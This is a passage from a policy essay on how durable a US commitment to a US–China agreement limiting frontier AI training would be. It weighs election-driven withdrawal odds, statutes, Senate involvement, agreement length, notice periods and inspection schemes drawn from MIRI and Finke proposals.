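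The formula favours treaties because it covers only promises that take effect. Suppose a treaty on computing power had a 25 percent chance of approval and an r of 0.15. Its chance of being in force after three elections would be 0.25 × 0.85³, or about 15 percent. An executive limit that was certain to take effect, with an r of 0.3, would have a 34 percent chance. On these invented numbers, the executive limit is the better choice even though it is the weaker form. But a partner that waits for ratification loses little if the Senate rejects the treaty, while one that complies with an executive limit for years may lose a great deal if the next president abandons it. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether the partner can wait for ratification.

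The formula is crude in other ways. A president can reverse course between elections, as Ronald Reagan did on SALT II, and a later president can rejoin an agreement, as Biden did with the Paris Agreement. AI also changes much faster than missiles do. By 2029, a president of either party might think a limit set in 2027 is pointless or badly wrong, which would raise r.

### Giving Americans a reason to keep the promise

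A statute would probably do the most to make a US commitment on AI reliable. Congress could copy the 2023 law on NATO and forbid a president to leave the AI agreement without its approval. Legal limits on AI companies in the statute would matter more, because they would remain in force even if a president withdrew from the agreement, unless Congress had written the statute to lapse at that point.

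Congress would very likely write it that way, since few members would vote to keep American companies under a limit after China had left the agreement. A compromise would be to lift the limit only if the other side withdraws or breaks the rules. After Trump refused in 2017 to certify Iran's compliance with the nuclear deal, a partner should want the statute to rely on a technical body's findings, rather than the president's certification, to decide whether the rules have been broken.

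Even a good statute would face lobbying from the companies it restricts. American businesses stood to lose money if the United States abandoned the Algiers Accords or the North American trade agreement, but the leading AI laboratories might expect to earn more if a new president dropped a limit on training.

The partner could give some American companies a stake in the commitment, for example by tying its compliance to purchases of American chips. But this would be difficult with China. Bessent said China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it may buy with a licence, and the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to AsiaOne. Schumer and other politicians who want tighter chip controls would also object to selling China more chips in return for a promise about training.

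Bringing senators into the talks is easy and has a good precedent. Woodrow Wilson took no senators to Paris in 1919, and the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles. In 1945 the American delegation that negotiated the United Nations Charter included the Democrat Tom Connally and the Republican Arthur Vandenberg, and the Senate approved the charter 89–2. The war had also changed many senators' minds by then, so the delegation does not fully explain the vote. For an AI agreement, the administration would need at least one influential Republican alongside someone like Van Hollen. Semafor found in May that the argument over talking to China about AI did not divide neatly by party, which makes such a Republican easier to find. If senators of both parties have helped write an agreement, a later president of either party will find it harder to describe it as the other party's work.

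### When the agreement should end

Drafts of an AI agreement differ on how long it should last. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, would halt development until it can proceed safely, potentially for decades. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), their conditions for ending the halt include a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligent AI work, strong controls on misuse, and a global AI project under international monitoring. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council governing the agreement, and governments could change the computing thresholds after the agreement took effect.

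These conditions follow from the danger that Scher and colleagues want to prevent. If the danger lasts for thirty years, an agreement that expires after five does not remove it. But these conditions are much less suited to American politics. Twenty years contain five presidential elections, and at r = 0.3 the promise would have only a 0.17 probability of surviving all five. A president who wanted to leave could also say that the experts would never reach a consensus.

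Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, proposes a shorter, five-year agreement among China and the members of NATO. During that time a new organisation would work out when governments could safely relax the limit. If they could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A five-year term beginning in mid-2027 would include only the 2028 election, so at r = 0.3 the agreement would have a 0.70 probability of lasting the full term. The extension would also include the 2032 election, which would lower the probability of lasting the full seven years to 0.49.

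A short term also makes it easier for an American president to keep a promise he dislikes, since he can wait for it to expire. Barbara Koremenos made a similar point about the temporary quotas in the coffee agreements. But Finke sees a serious drawback in that companies expecting the limit to end would spend the last year or two buying chips and building data centres, and would lobby against renewal. The partner might then face a burst of American AI training on the day the agreement expired. The partner would have known the date for five years, though, and could have prepared as well.

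### Four months' notice

Finke would also let a country leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He bases the figure on the time it takes to build a data centre, imagining a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one is twelve months. With four months' notice, a member could be free of the limit by about the time the outsider was ready to train. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements that Finke cites.

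He wants to protect a member that leaves because of an outsider. A partner worried about an American exit has the opposite interest, because it needs time to get its own chips and engineers ready before the United States starts training again. A year's notice would therefore be much better for it than four months. But a president who thinks the country is in danger may stop complying before a longer notice period ends.

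A four-month notice period gives a partner some protection against withdrawal by a defeated president, but none against withdrawal by a newly elected one. If a president loses on 7 November 2028 and gives notice the next day, he will leave office before the withdrawal takes effect, and his successor can cancel it. A new president who gave notice on 20 January 2029 would complete the withdrawal by 20 May.

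The requirement to cite extraordinary events would probably not slow a president down much. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had similar wording, and George W. Bush still withdrew from it. Finke himself rates such clauses low on verifiability, since a government decides for itself whether an event is extraordinary. He would leave out the right to withdraw if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Omitting it would make an American exit unlawful in most circumstances, but not impossible.

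Finke assumes that major powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That may be too optimistic about the United States. Averell Schmidt measured only a small loss of new agreements after treaty exits, and that loss would hardly deter a president who believed that more computing power would win a race with China.

### Inspections and small steps

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research institute that favours strong nuclear forces, apply their view of American institutions to AI. They expect the United States to obey an agreement while China cheats, leaving only the United States bound in practice. A large training run would indeed be hard to hide in the United States, because it needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and many engineers who might talk.

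China has no reason to rely on American whistleblowers to reveal cheating, particularly if a training run took place at a secret military site. It also has to worry that the United States might openly withdraw. If the United States cannot cheat, it has all the more reason to want inspections of a partner that can. The premise that only the partner can cheat is therefore an argument against an agreement without verification, and it rules out an agreement altogether only if verification does not work.

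Scher and colleagues assume that neither side trusts the other. Under their plan, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and put any group larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, in monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take roughly two years, running efficiently, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States and China could each check the other with its own inspectors and intelligence agencies, so neither would have to rely only on an international body.

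They concede that better algorithms could undermine the plan, because a company could then train a dangerous model with less computing power. They would therefore also restrict some AI research, which is much harder to check. They also concede that inspections might leak sensitive information. For that reason, the Senate might well forbid inspectors to take data out of an American data centre, much as it did with chemical samples. China would then demand the same exception.

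Inspections can be useful without catching everything. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped and China secretly carried on at its present pace, China would catch up in about seven months. If inspectors discovered the cheating within two months, the United States would keep most of its lead. If the United States cheated instead and was caught as quickly, its lead would have grown to about nine months. China would be worse off, but it could resume training at once, because a limit on training does not require anyone to give up chips or expertise. It could therefore recover faster than a country that had scrapped its missiles.

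The same feature makes it fairly easy to proceed in small steps. The United States and China could begin by defining an incident and reporting a few of them. Next they could exchange lists of large data centres, then admit inspectors to one site each, and only then accept a limit on large-scale training for six months at a time. If the United States stopped at any stage, China would have lost some secrecy and at most about six months of such training. But the early steps do little to reduce the danger, and AI may advance faster than the negotiations.

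Finke describes a more radical proposal, in which each country would hold digital keys to the others' AI infrastructure and could stop their training by withholding them. This would address the fear of an American exit better than any statute or notice period, because existing American machines would still need a Chinese key even if a new president renounced the agreement, though he could start building new ones. Finke does not assume that the technology will be available. Even if it were, it is hard to imagine 67 senators, or 60, voting to give China the power to shut down American data centres.
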